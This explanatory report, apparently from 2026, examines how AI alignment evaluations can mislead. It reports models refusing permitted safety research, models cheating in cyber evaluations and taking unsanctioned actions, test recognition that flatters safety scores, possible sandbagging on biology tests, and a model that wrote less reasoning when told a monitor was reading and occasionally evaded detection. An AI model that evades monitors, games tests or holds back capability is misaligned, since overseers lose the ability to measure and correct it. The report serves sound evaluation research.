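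Needless refusal, by contrast, clearly declined. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

Anthropic also considered Mythos Preview its riskiest release in terms of alignment, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If misconduct becomes half as common but each case does three times the harm, total harm rises by 50%. Most safety benchmarks measure only how often a model misbehaves, so they would show this as an improvement.

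Comparing developers is no simpler. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. But in the real incident during AISI's testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of the situations they take to be real and never in those they recognise as tests. If the weaker model recognises 10% of tests and the stronger one 50%, their measured rates of misconduct are 18% and 10%. The stronger model seems safer, although it would behave no better in ordinary use.

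Researchers usually measure this recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Later measurements are mostly higher in newer models:

- In the simulated coding work, the rate was 2.8% for Sol and 9.6% for Astra.
- In six Apollo Research environments, it was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.
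- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognition than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI.

The trend has exceptions. Souly and colleagues found less unprompted recognition in the Opus 4.5 preview than in Sonnet 4.5.

Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misconduct it observed in Astra are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because of this recognition and because it had only three days to test the model. That caution applies to the fall in falsified labels from 36% to 0.17%.

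OpenAI checked whether Astra's better results in the simulated coding work could be due to Astra recognising the test. It removed every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also asked a judge model to tell simulated records from real ones. The judge mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Both checks support a real improvement, but neither can detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, argues that Astra may do this.

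Recognizing a test can also worsen a model's safety score. A model that treats its environment as simulated may attack it because the attack seems harmless, and Astra often considered whether AISI's supply-chain test was a simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified the simulation, the 29.2% figure would overstate the danger outside the test. But AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then took out-of-scope actions.

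Even capability scores may be distorted when a model notices it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi's best guess is that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's and Sequitur's tests measured different skills.

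### Reasoning that monitors cannot see

Astra did worse than Sol on monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can detect misconduct from what a model writes and does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less reasoning and occasionally escaped detection.

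Astra can solve much harder problems than earlier models without writing out steps. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites AISI's finding that Astra correctly answers half of mathematics problems that are about 30 minutes long, almost eight times the length for its nearest competitor. OpenAI found that this ability correlates with a model's control over what its written reasoning contains, but has not established the cause.

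Lower monitorability also weakens the evidence from the simulated coding work, because OpenAI identified misconduct largely from the models' reasoning. Serious flags fell from 73 to 34, but some of that drop could have occurred because the reasoning revealed less. This effect should be smaller for actions such as deleting files, which are visible without the reasoning, than for subtle deception.

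### What developers report

Developers do not seem to have followed Ren and colleagues' 2024 recommendation to report capabilities correlations, at least for their own safety evaluations. In the alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI compares failure rates between a few models but does not report how those rates correlate with capability. It does disclose which tests it built after training ended and how often the models' reasoning mentioned being tested, both of which help readers judge the scores. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* disputes OpenAI's broader conclusion, arguing that scores on everyday tasks cannot support general claims about alignment.

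OpenAI could use its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as a capability scale, but thezvi notes that it has few data points. With only five models, a rank correlation would have to be perfect to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling models from several developers would enlarge the sample, but would also introduce the differences in safety training that complicated the agent-safety panels.

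Outsiders cannot easily calculate the correlation between capability and safety scores from published system cards. OpenAI warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, datasets and graders change. Within three weeks of publishing the Astra card, it updated some of the alignment tests and added new scores for the same model.
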